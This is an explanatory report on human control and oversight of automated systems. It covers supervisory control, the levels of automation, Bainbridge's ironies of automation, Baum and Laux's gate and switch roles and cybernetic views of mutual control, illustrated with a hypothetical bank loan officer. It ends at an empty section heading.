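# Human control of machines when human and machine are not separate

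## Control, feedback and the assumption that human and machine are separate

Human control of a machine means, roughly, that a person can decide what the machine should bring about and can count on it to do so. The classic picture puts that person outside the machine. A driver or an operator judges the situation, gives a command, sees what the machine does and gives another command if necessary. Cyberneticians, who study control and communication in machines and living things, have long doubted this picture. So have human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment such as cockpits and control rooms. More recently, writers on machine learning, which produces programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer, have raised similar doubts. The doubts are strongest where the machine learns from its users, gives answers that vary from one occasion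 to the next, and influences what they think.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects several meanings of "control" from different fields. In military writing, it means a commander's authority over subordinate organisations. In writing on management, it means the process by which managers ensure that their staff carry out a strategy. In control engineering, it means making an output, *y*, behave in a desired way by manipulating an input, *u*. The paper itself defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and nobody controls a fair lottery by buying a ticket.

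They also warn against the terms "control-er" and "control-ee", which leave out the setting of goals and assume an asymmetry that may not exist. They refer instead to an entity, which sets the goal, and a system, which the entity uses to reach it. In their account, the two can be completely separate, overlap or coincide, and the classic picture describes only the first case.

### Controller, controlled system and feedback

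A car's cruise control shows the basic parts of a control system. The driver sets a speed, such as 110 kilometres an hour. A computer reads the car's actual speed from a sensor, compares it with 110, and opens or closes the throttle to reduce the difference. The computer is the *controller*, the part that issues commands to reach a goal. The engine and car are the *controlled system*, the part whose behaviour those commands are meant to determine. Each throttle setting is a *command*. The speed reading sent back to the computer is *feedback*, the return of a system's output as an input to whatever acts on the system next. When the car slows on a hill, the reading falls below 110 and the computer opens the throttle, although it has no information about the hill.

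Without the sensor, the throttle would stay at one setting and the car would lose speed on every climb. Engineers call that arrangement open loop, and the one with the sensor closed loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, defines feedback as an interaction between two or more dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time) in which each influences the others. The car and the computer fit that definition because they act on each other. Feedback lets the car hold its speed on a slope or with a heavy load. But a badly designed loop can become unstable, and the connection makes the behaviour of each part depend on the other.

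The driver belongs to a second, slower loop around the first. She watches the road and the speedometer, lowers the target speed in rain, and brakes when a lorry pulls out. The engineer Thomas Sheridan named this arrangement *supervisory control*. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) adopts his definition, in which human operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the inner control loop. People usually control a machine this way when it is too fast or too complicated to steer by hand.

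### The separation assumption

To describe the driver as an outside controller is to assume something about her, something about the car, and something about how an engineer may study the two. The *separation assumption* has three parts accordingly:

- the human judges independently of the machine;
- the machine's way of responding is fixed;
- each of them can be analysed and tested alone.

This report uses this division to organize the dispute, but the writers involved might not divide the subject the same way. The division is useful because each part gives the person in charge something different, and a machine can take away one of these benefits while leaving the others.

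A fixed machine is predictable. The extreme case is the dancing figures on a music box, an example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In a passage quoted in an Open University course text, Wiener calls the figures "blind, deaf and dumb". The mechanism drives them but receives nothing back from them, and they cannot depart from their pattern. Regulators of medical software have relied on a milder version of the same property. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Watts in the trade press, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that returns the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A program can meet the first condition, repeatability, without meeting the second, constancy. For example, a program that its maker updates every month may be perfectly repeatable between updates. The FDA's glossary of digital-health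 terms contrasts locked models with continual learning, in which the same inputs may produce different outputs before and after a change.

Regulators need a machine to stay constant because a test result describes only the version tested. Under an FDA discussion paper on software that learns, a maker would therefore have to make a new submission if a modification significantly affected the device's performance or safety, altered its intended use, or introduced a major change to the algorithm. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* treats this as an "update problem" that drugs and ordinary devices seldom raise. A regulator can either authorise only the version the maker submitted or allow the algorithm to keep learning, and much of the benefit of such algorithms comes from the learning. Keeping an algorithm predictable therefore sacrifices some of its benefit, and a maker may have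 good reasons to let it change.

A person who judges independently of a machine can catch its errors. Rahwan describes a credit-scoring system that classes an adult as ineligible because somebody mistyped the applicant's age. A person looking at the applicant's photograph may notice the mistake, because they are judging from evidence that the program did not use. In the strict sense, an *independent check* is a review whose errors are not correlated with the errors of the thing reviewed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants who would not repay, a model wrongly recommends approving 100. A reviewer who misses one bad application in ten, whatever the model recommended, will approve about ten of those 100. If the reviewer goes along with the model in 60 of the 100 cases, 60 bad loans go through, and the reviewer's error rate on files read without the model would not reveal the problem. Psychologists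 call one source of correlated errors *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

Testing components separately helps establish who is responsible for a failure. Engineers can disconnect the cruise-control computer, measure how the car responds to each throttle setting, and calculate how the two will behave once connected. If the car later accelerates out of control, they can look for the part that no longer behaves as it did in its test. The same reasoning lets an inquiry assign a fault to the manufacturer, the mechanic or the driver. Rahwan lists accountability as the second major function of a human in an automated process, after catching errors, because someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it. He includes both the operator of a drone and the programmers of a self-driving car,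 whose feedback loop takes years to complete. An inquiry can blame such people fairly only if it can distinguish their contribution from the machine's.

Some machines are hard to test separately, even before the human's part is considered. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this point about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. These programs use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks without an instruction for each step. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so part of the assessment has to happen while it runs, with a person watching.

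### Commands to a probabilistic system

Turning the key of a car is a command in the simplest sense. It closes a circuit, and the engine starts unless something is broken. Engineers write the output as a function of the input, *y* = *f*(*u*), so anyone who knows *f* knows what the command will do.

A *probabilistic system* is one in which the input affects the probability of each output but does not determine which one occurs. The notation changes to *y* ~ *p*(*y* | *u*), meaning that the system draws *y* at random, with probabilities that depend on *u*. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, commonly work this way. A user's request makes some continuations much more likely than others, and the program draws one, a word or piece of a word at a time. The same request can produce a good summary on one occasion and a summary with an invented figure on another, even when nothing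 has malfunctioned.

Suppose a probabilistic model recommends approving a certain loan file with probability 0.8. Ten runs on that file will all agree only about 11 times in 100. Someone who writes better instructions might raise the probability to 0.95, and so have real influence over the model, but there may be no wording that raises it to 1. A mechanic can learn a good deal about an ignition circuit from one turn of the key, whereas testing a probabilistic system gives evidence about its failure rate but cannot guarantee the result of the next case. A system that fails on average once in 100 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so even a run of 300 successes only suggests that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

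Randomness and learning are distinct properties. A die is random but does not learn, because its distribution stays the same however often people throw it. A learning system changes *f* or *p* as data come in. In terms of the FDA's definition, randomness removes repeatability, while learning removes constancy. Many current systems have both properties, which is one reason writers on the subject often treat them as one.

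### Three uses of "human in the loop"

Companies and legislators often promise a "human in the loop" to reassure the public about an automated system. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three lineages that have converged as companies deploy AI systems at scale.

One idea of human control comes from aviation, where the human is an operator who prevents harm. In Rahwan's example, a pilot watches over an autopilot to make the passengers safer. The autopilot flies without her help, but she has to notice when it is going wrong and take over. This is close to what most people now mean by *human oversight*, which is monitoring and intervention by a person who is prepared and able to reduce a system's risks.

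In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human is the person who authorises force. A computer may find and track the target, but the weapon does not fire until somebody approves. Rahwan mentions the hope that a drone's operator would recognise a civilian whom the vision system had taken for a combatant, so the two uses overlap. The emphasis still differs, because the authoriser makes a decision without which the process yields no output, whereas the pilot can stop or change a process that is already under way and does not need her. The stricter writers call the pilot a human *on* the loop.

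In machine learning, "human in the loop" refers to people whose input trains the model. Rahwan includes workers who label pictures for a training set and anyone who marks an email as spam, which helps the filter classify later emails. The FDA's glossary limits the phrase to repeated interaction between people and a model, and classes a single round of labelling before training as ordinary supervised learning. Under either definition, the human's input affects what the machine does later but may not affect what it is doing now. A worker who labels photographs can be a human in the loop in Rahwan's sense and still be unable to stop anything the finished model does.

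The ambiguity matters because one person increasingly fills all three roles. Mitchell and colleagues observe that AI agents ask their users for permission as they work, which makes the user an overseer too. They also observe that developers train these systems with human feedback and often judge them by signals such as how frequently users disapprove. A click on "approve" can then authorise an action, count as proof that somebody checked it, and be used to train the next version of the system.

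### The loan officer

A hypothetical bank uses a model to recommend whether to approve or reject each loan application. A loan officer sees the recommendation while she reads the file, then makes the decision, and no loan goes out without her signature. The bank stores each file with her decision and retrains the model on these records every three months, so that the next version will recommend what she would have decided. It could train on repayments instead, but these take years to come in, and rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

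The officer is a human in the loop in all three senses: she catches bad recommendations, authorises the loan, and makes the decisions that serve as the model's training labels. She and the model also form a feedback loop in the engineers' sense, because the model's output is an input to her judgement, which in turn is an input to the next model.

Particular details of the set-up leave each part of the separation assumption open to question. The officer sees the recommendation before she decides. Her independence would be much easier to defend if she had to write down her own decision first. The bank also retrains the model on her decisions. If it kept one version permanently, the model would be as fixed as a locked medical device, though its recommendations might still vary at random. The bank can test the model on 1,000 old files, and test the officer on the same files with the recommendations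 hidden, but neither result shows how she decides when she can see a recommendation, or what the model will recommend after a year of learning from decisions it helped to shape.

There are three competing views of this arrangement. The first treats the officer as an outside controller, whose authority over the model the bank can and should preserve. The second, with roots in cybernetics and human-factors research, treats officer and model as one system, and some of its defenders hold that control runs equally in both directions, as it does between a thermostat and a room. The third, from machine learning, treats the officer's decisions as evidence from which the model should infer what she or the bank wants, so a rejection informs the model as well as overruling it. The views differ on five questions: whether randomness or feedback breaks the separation between officer and model; whether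 the officer's judgement can stay independent of recommendations she reads all day; whether her decisions reshape the model she is judging; who is responsible for a bad loan to which both contributed; and what an overseer can still achieve from inside the process she oversees.

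## The case for a human controller outside the machine

Engineers developed the idea of an outside controller in most detail for machines that nobody could stand next to. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Suppose a technician on a ship has to unscrew a nut on the seabed. She could steer every movement of the arm with a joystick, but the picture is murky and the signals may arrive late. She could instead give the arm's computer a short program to grip the nut, turn it, pull gently, and repeat until it comes free. The computer would make the small corrections while she watched and interrupted if something went wrong.

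### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The technician is practising supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the name to the way a supervisor deals with staff. She gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and summarise the results for her. In a looser sense, the term also covers cases where the computer runs no inner loop and only translates the supervisor's commands into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The supervisor may not be able to tell the difference, because she sees and acts through the computer in both cases.

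The human controller plans what the computer should do, instructs it, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience so that she can plan better. These five steps form loops of different lengths. She makes small adjustments continually while monitoring, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and the lessons she draws may not affect her plans for a long time. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six functions, adding the diagnosis of problems before intervention. He calls it silly to treat automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive, since some combination of the two, usually with the human as supervisor, works better than either alone.

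Authority in this arrangement runs downwards, from supervisor to machine. Sheridan and Hennessy's report places two subsystems at different levels of a hierarchy if control passes between them in only one direction. It also says that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Research on manual control had treated human and machine as impossible to analyse separately, because a person steering by hand and the machine constantly respond to each other. A supervisor acts only occasionally and does more thinking than manual work. A defender of the outside controller can therefore argue that automation moves the person further outside the machine by taking over the control loop that connected them most tightly.

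The same report complicates this argument. Sheridan and Hennessy write that an intelligent computer must model an operator's decision style and preferences to support the strategies she chooses. If the computer keeps updating that model, it no longer responds in a fixed way, and some of the behavior she has to predict depends on her own style and preferences.

Sheridan and Verplank are also the source of a scale of ten levels of automation. Most writers now use a shortened version, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It runs roughly as follows:

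1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It reduces them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out the recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
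9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without reference to the person.

The hypothetical bank's model is at level 4 if the officer signs and sends the loan herself, and at level 5 if the software pays out when she clicks "approve". A single level doesn't show which parts of a task the computer does and which it leaves to a person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a dynamic control task in which performance was worse when human and computer generated the options jointly than when either generated them alone. When the computer selected among the options, operators had a lower workload and a better awareness of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. One experiment cannot settle how to divide work in general, but this one gives some support to having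 either the human or the computer draw up the options, rather than both together.

### When separation is a good approximation

Strictly speaking, no human supervisor meets the standards of control theory. To apply that theory, an engineer needs equations for how the process responds to inputs and disturbances, a numerical measure of good performance, and a list of the available means of control. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that human supervision will always fall short because nobody fully understands the real process, there are usually as many measures of good performance as there are people, and humans have limited speed, power and precision.

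The idea of a controller outside the machine can still be a close approximation. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to enter and presses "door open" to reopen doors that are closing automatically. She knows what the button does, can see the doorway, has enough time to act, and has done this often. When a supervisor has all four advantages, it is reasonable to treat her as separate from the machine.

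An operator can understand how a machine responds without knowing exactly what it will do. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest asking operators to state the probability of each possible response to each possible action, then comparing these predictions with the results. The US Weather Service had by then collected such judgements from its forecasters for about 15 years. An operator who makes many confident predictions that turn out wrong needs better training or information. The test also suits probabilistic systems. If a loan officer expects a model to recommend approving a certain kind of file 80 per cent of the time, and it does, she understands the model fairly well even though she cannot predict its next recommendation. After the bank retrains the model, she may have to relearn how it responds.

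She must also be able to see the machine's state, and separation can make this harder. Activities at different levels of a hierarchy are only loosely connected, so a supervisor at the top can ignore most of what happens below. Sheridan and Hennessy consider this efficient in normal operation but warn that it can make the state of the system very hard to assess when something goes wrong.

An operator who misjudges a machine may intervene too rarely, because it has always worked before, because she forgets, or because she wants to avoid responsibility. She may also intervene too often, because she distrusts it or likes to be involved, and her corrections can then make the process unstable. Her behaviour depends on how trustworthy the machine seems to her, however reliable it actually is.

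The need for time and practice is where the field's own best-known objection begins.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that automation can expand the human operator's problems instead of removing them. The paper examines process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, where computers run normal operation and a person takes over when conditions become abnormal.

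Her argument starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and want to eliminate him. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also leaves the operator with whatever tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. Mostly, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

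Taking over requires skills that decline without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become inexperienced again. When he takes over, he will struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudgment. Something is probably also wrong with the process by then, so it needs unusual actions. Bainbridge points out that he should then be more skilled than average and have less to do.

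The operator's knowledge also suffers. People recall knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but a person who has to step in suddenly must act on minimal information.

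Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, but it is then unclear who will notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

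Bainbridge sees a more serious difficulty in asking the operator to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than he does. She calls this "an impossible task". If a programmer can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check each step in real time. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why his judgement should prevail when he and the computer disagree.

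That last step can be disputed, because a checker who is less accurate than the machine can still be useful. Suppose the bank's model gives the wrong recommendation on 50 of 1,000 loan files, and the officer, working without it, would get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 140 files, and the model will be wrong on 45 of these. If the bank lets the officer overrule the model every time, it ends up with her 100 errors instead of the model's 50. If it instead re-examines the files on which they disagree, it will be reviewing 45 of the model's 50 mistakes. This works only if the officer judges independently and the bank does not automatically adopt her answer. Re-examination also takes time, which an operator in a failing plant may not have.

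The rest of the argument is harder to answer, and Bainbridge's own remedies are demanding. She suggests that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault. She wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Where failures develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues against building the process at all. Successful systems that rarely need intervention may need the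 greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's operator still stands outside the process rather than merging with the machine into one mind. He struggles because he has been away from the process too long to control it well. She presents this as a paradox, in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. Her short paper draws on other researchers' studies, and much of its argument depends on long quiet periods and sudden emergencies. The loan officer has neither, since she reads files all day and can put a difficult one aside, but she may lose practice at forming an opinion before she sees the recommendation.

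*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the charge from automation to training, procedures and design, which human-factors engineers also use to keep people's behaviour within bounds. It argues that few of these measures would work without the variability they are supposed to suppress. Sheridan and Hennessy had already warned in 1984 against eliminating all variation in how operators work, because people develop skill by cutting corners and trying new things.

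### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the main modern defence of an outside role for humans, and they start by narrowing what "outside" means. They think the image of a person "in" or "on" a loop confuses more than it clarifies, and ask instead what would happen if the person did nothing.

A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without her. Her role is called *constitutive* and compared to a gate. A person is on the loop if she can stop or change a process that runs without her. Her role is called *corrective* and compared to a switch. Someone whose signature is needed for a decision to take effect is a gate, even if signing has become routine. Someone who watches a process and deliberately leaves it alone makes no causal difference to that decision, but her presence still matters because she would have stopped a bad one.

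Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, although the scale presents this as one more step towards machine authority. Suppose the officer falls ill with 40 recommended loans on her desk. The applicants wait at level 5, where the computer needs her approval, but the loans go out at level 6, where she has only a limited time to object. A bank that moves from level 5 to level 6 might see no difference on an ordinary day, when the officer reads every file and agrees with most of the recommendations.

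The human controller's role depends on the decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but selects routes unless she overrides it. She is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. The car also brakes in emergencies too quickly for her to intervene, but she may still influence the braking if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings of correction. *Synchronous* correction happens before a particular decision takes effect, usually by someone watching in real time. A bank that holds all loans until an evening review still allows synchronous correction, because the reviewer can stop each one. *Asynchronous* correction comes afterwards. Someone reads the logs every day or audits the system every week, then adjusts it or has it retrained, which affects later decisions but not those already made. *Anticipatory*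 correction sets limits in advance, such as the braking thresholds or a ceiling on the size of automatic loans. Every design choice restricts a machine in some way, so Baum and Laux count setting limits as correction only if it concerns a live process in a particular setting and people can revise the limits after seeing how the machine behaves. They suggest that anticipatory correction may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to correct them as they go.

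Two people with the same power to stop a machine may differ in whether they judge separately from it or through it, so Baum and Laux add a second distinction. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgement by independent means. For example, a radiologist who looks at a mammogram after a program has flagged possible abnormalities still examines the image and considers the patient's history. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the person's judgement could not have the same content without the machine's representations. This distinction is a matter of degree and is independent of the one between gate and switch, so there are four combinations.

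| Role in the decision | Separate thinking (complementary) | Merged thinking (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (in the loop) | A judge sees a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending, weighs it with other considerations, and decides on parole or a sentence. | A surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display that shows tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see. |
| Switch (on the loop) | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and intervenes when her own assessment calls for it. | A clinician oversees an intensive-care warning system that has changed her understanding of which patients are in danger. |

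The loan officer seems to belong with the judge, because she has to sign and could have assessed the file alone. But a reviewer who is able to work independently may still copy the recommendation at the end of a long day. Baum and Laux themselves cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk scores altered people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. The people in Baum and Laux's "separate" column are therefore capable of an independent check, but may not carry one out.

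### Separation as a requirement

Baum and Laux treat human oversight as a corrective role that also requires preparation and a real ability to reduce the system's risks. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case but never thinks about it is in the loop without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux therefore suggest that the EU AI Act's demand for effective oversight (Article 14) may protect people better than the rule against solely automated decisions in EU data-protection law (GDPR Article 22).

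This gives defenders of the outside-controller view a better answer to Bainbridge than denying her observations. They can concede that people lose their skills, stop paying attention and adopt the machine's opinions, and treat separation as something an organisation has to build. Companies treat the independence of auditors in much the same way. Nobody assumes that auditors are naturally immune to a client's influence, and evidence that they grow too close to their clients is usually taken as a reason for stricter rules.

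The bank would turn each part of the separation assumption into an instruction. The officer would record her own decision before seeing the model's recommendation. The model would stay unchanged between releases, and the bank would test each new version before using it. The bank would also test the officer with and without recommendations to measure how much they affected her. She might decide some files each week without the model, like Bainbridge's period of manual control in every shift. These measures require time and staff, and they give up some of the speed the bank bought the model for.

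A requirement of this kind is useful only if people can meet it. No rule will enable a person to watch a quiet screen attentively for eight hours, and a company that relies on her doing so has no effective overseer, regardless of its procedures. Supporters of the defence must therefore reject some systems, or at least replace the watcher with limits set in advance.

### The clinician and the officer

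Baum and Laux's intensive-care clinician is a difficult case for the requirement because her position fully satisfies it. The system monitors patients and issues alerts without her, and she can change its priorities, adjust its thresholds or act when it has missed something. But after long use she has absorbed its way of perceiving risk, and she draws on it even when she overrides an alert. Baum and Laux call this "normatively precarious" because effective oversight requires some ability to assess the system independently, and her dependence on its representations weakens that ability.

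They offer the case as an illustration, without data on how often or how much clinicians change in this way, and leave measuring such effects to empirical research. The case may also show less than it seems to. Every clinician learns to recognise danger from some source, such as a textbook, a senior colleague or a paper scoring chart. An independent check depends on whether her errors coincide with the system's. A clinician who has learned the system's patterns may still notice a loose sensor or a patient whose colour has changed. She is much less likely to notice a type of decline that the system has never flagged, because her own training now has the same gap. A hospital could test for this by giving the same past cases to clinicians who have used the system and to others who have not. It would need to keep finding clinicians who have not used it, which becomes harder as the system spreads.

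The other hard case is what Baum and Laux call *role duality*, where one person both acts and oversees. A driver may have to act as a gate by setting the destination and as a switch by supervising the automated driving. Baum and Laux see no contradiction in this, because the roles remain distinct even when one person holds both. But someone whose action the process requires is a component of it. She has an interest in keeping it moving, and her familiarity with it may make her less critical. The loan officer is in this position if the bank also expects her to report when the model is going wrong, because each warning would raise questions about the loans she has already approved.

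Baum and Laux propose two remedies. The first is to divide oversight into layers, with one person watching individual decisions, another reviewing patterns across many of them, and a third checking compliance with the law and the organisation's rules. A reviewer at a higher level can provide the distance that the officer lacks. The second is to design the system to flag cases where the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They acknowledge that neither remedy removes the tension.

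Both remedies have limits in the bank's case. The officer can stop a bad loan before the money leaves, but she is the person whose independence is most in doubt. A reviewer who studies 1,000 decisions at the end of the quarter may be more independent, but she can correct only the next quarter's lending unless the bank holds its loans until she has finished. The benchmark is also hard to find. Past decisions are unsuitable if officers saw the model's recommendations before making them, and repayment records are as slow and incomplete for this purpose as they were for training. The bank could have a few officers decide a random sample of files without the model, but they would have to be officers who had not already learned from it what a risky applicant looks like.

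## The view that human and machine form one system

The bank may struggle to find loan officers whose judgement its model has not already influenced. Cyberneticians and many human-factors researchers see this influence as the normal result of people and machines working together, and they would study the officer and the model as a pair before studying either alone. People who think the human controller should stand outside the system would call it a fault that better procedures should repair.

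The view that human and machine form one system makes two claims. The first, about method, is that testing a person and a machine separately does not show how they will behave together. The second, about power, is that the person and the machine control each other. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, as some aviation engineers have done.

### The thermostat and the heater

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argued for the claim about power with the example of a thermostat, a switch that compares a room's temperature with the temperature someone has chosen and turns a heater on or off. The traditional description is that the switch controls the heater. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, Glanville (1982) pointed out that the heater also "at least partially controls" the thermostat, because the switch changes state in response to the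 room's temperature, which the heater partly produces. Which of them counts as the controller therefore depends on a point of view.

Thirty years later, Glanville went further in *A (Cybernetic) Musing* (2012) and placed control *between* the elements, in their joint behaviour. In his account, the real thermostat is the whole arrangement of switch, heater and room. Cybernetic control means keeping a balance, and it assumes that errors will always occur and need continual correction. This differs from the usual idea of control as one thing's power over another, of which the dictator is the extreme case.

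Glanville also suggests that people overlook the return path from room to switch because it uses so little energy that engineers could treat it as a minor addition to a one-way process. The English cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had insisted that such systems obey laws of information rather than thermodynamics, and by that standard a tiny signal can matter as much as a large flow of heat. Energy use is also a poor guide to control because the heater uses far more energy than the switch that turns it on.

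If "controller" is a role, an observer has to assign it. A manager at the bank might conclude from the signatures that the officer controls the model. An analyst who noticed that the officer's approvals rose after each new release might conclude from the same records that the model controls her. Cyberneticians call the study of such observers second-order cybernetics, and Glanville describes it as observation *in* the system instead of observation *of* it.

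However, mutual causation is easier to show than mutual control. The room's temperature causes the switch to open and close, but only the thermostat has a *set point*, a value that it acts to restore. If the set point is 20 degrees and someone opens a window, the room cools and the switch keeps the heater on longer to bring the temperature back towards 20. If the switch jams in the "on" position, the heater does nothing to return the switch to a preferred state, and the room gets hotter until it loses heat as fast as it gains it. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, as Chin and colleagues define it, the heater controls nothing and, strictly speaking, neither does the thermostat, since the occupant chose the 20 degrees.

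The best reply builds on that last point. The occupant also responds to the room. She turns the dial up when she feels cold and down when she worries about the heating bill, so in this larger loop the heater affects the set point too.

The reply is stronger when both sides have something to restore. The loan officer has a sense of how much risk the bank should accept, and she corrects recommendations that depart from it. The bank retrains the model to reduce its disagreement with her. Each can then move the other towards a target, and reading recommendations for a year may change her idea of acceptable risk. Their control is still unequal, because she can decide that the bank should lend less and act on that decision, whereas the model's target is the one the bank chose. Glanville's cautious 1982 wording, which includes "partially", withstands the objection better than his later claim that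 control belongs to no single element.

### Requisite variety

Glanville supports his account with Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. Variety here means the number of different states something can be in, or different things it can do. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to counter.

Suppose a ferry crosses a river whose current can have any of 12 strengths, and that with the rudder in a given position, each strength carries the ferry to a different landing place. If the rudder has only two positions, at most two of the currents can lead to the same landing place. The ferry will therefore end up in at least six different places, however skilfully the captain chooses. To reach the same jetty every time, she needs at least 12 rudder positions. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes, provided that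 different disturbances never lead to the same outcome under the same response.

Glanville uses the law to separate two meanings of control. A controlling system with less variety than the system it controls can only constrain it, which he considers undesirable. When the two have equal variety, they can reach a balance and share control. A reviewer who can only accept or reject a language model's reports has far less variety than the model, which can write an enormous number of different reports. She can constrain the model but cannot steer it towards a better report.

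The loan officer may still be able to prevent harm. Rejecting an application has the same outcome, no loan, whatever was wrong with it, so the condition behind the *D*/*R* limit does not hold. An officer with only a "reject" button could therefore stop every bad loan if she recognised them all. The bank would lose some good business, because a smaller loan or a higher rate might have suited some of the applicants she rejected. But a defender of the outside controller can fairly answer that a coarse control is enough for a coarse goal such as stopping bad loans.

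Equal variety does not establish shared control either. A pharmacist with a separate antidote for each of 20 poisons has all the variety she needs, but it would be strange to say that the poisons share control of the treatment. Ashby's law limits what a regulator can achieve, so Glanville also needs his thermostat argument to conclude that the regulated system is itself a controller.

### Pilot and aircraft

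The claim about method has better evidence, much of it from aviation. Before the Second World War, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan warned that the pilot's adaptability made a mathematical study of controlled flight almost impossible. A researcher might find the laws by which a pilot operated one machine, but the pilot would change his methods in another, perhaps without noticing. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote this warning and answer that the bigger obstacle was the lack of a theory of feedback. Engineers had a usable one by the early 1940s. During the war, Arnold Tustin applied it to men aiming power-driven guns, hoping to find a roughly linear relation between the error they saw and the movement they made.

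Later measurements of pilots led to a surprisingly simple result. A pilot behaves differently in different aircraft, but pilot and aircraft *together* behave in much the same way. Duane McRuer's *crossover model*, which *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) takes as its starting point, expresses this in one formula:

*H*(jω) × *A*(jω) ≈ ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

*H* describes how the human responds to an error, and *A* describes how the aircraft responds to the controls. Both depend on ω, the speed of an oscillation in radians per second, where 2π radians make one full swing. The letter j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to represent delays between oscillations. The delay τ includes the time signals take to travel and the lag of nerves and muscles. The *crossover frequency*, ω_c, is the speed of oscillation at which the human and aircraft together produce a correction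 as large as the error. The correction is larger than the error when the error oscillates more slowly than this, and smaller when it oscillates faster.

Dividing the formula by *A* gives the behaviour that it requires of the pilot in each kind of aircraft:

- If the stick sets a rate of turn, the aircraft already supplies the 1/(jω). The pilot only has to move the stick in proportion to the error.
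- If the stick sets a position directly, the pilot has to supply the 1/(jω) himself, by moving the stick further and further for as long as an error remains.
- If the stick sets an acceleration, the aircraft supplies 1/(jω) twice. The pilot has to cancel one of them by anticipating, which means responding to how fast the error is growing or shrinking.

The same pilot therefore acts as a different controller in each of the three aircraft, and predictions based on measurements of him in the first would be wrong for the third. According to MathWorks software documentation, when an aircraft's dynamics change, the pilot's change correspondingly.

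McRuer and Krendel say that this adaptation causes stress, demands concentration, and reduces the pilot's ability to cope with the unexpected. Two aircraft may therefore follow a course equally well but leave their pilots with very different capacity to handle an emergency. Tests that measure only how well pilot and aircraft perform together could miss this difference, so engineers also ask pilots to rate the aircraft and look for signs of strain, such as a change in heart rate.

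### A stable pilot, a stable aircraft and an unstable pair

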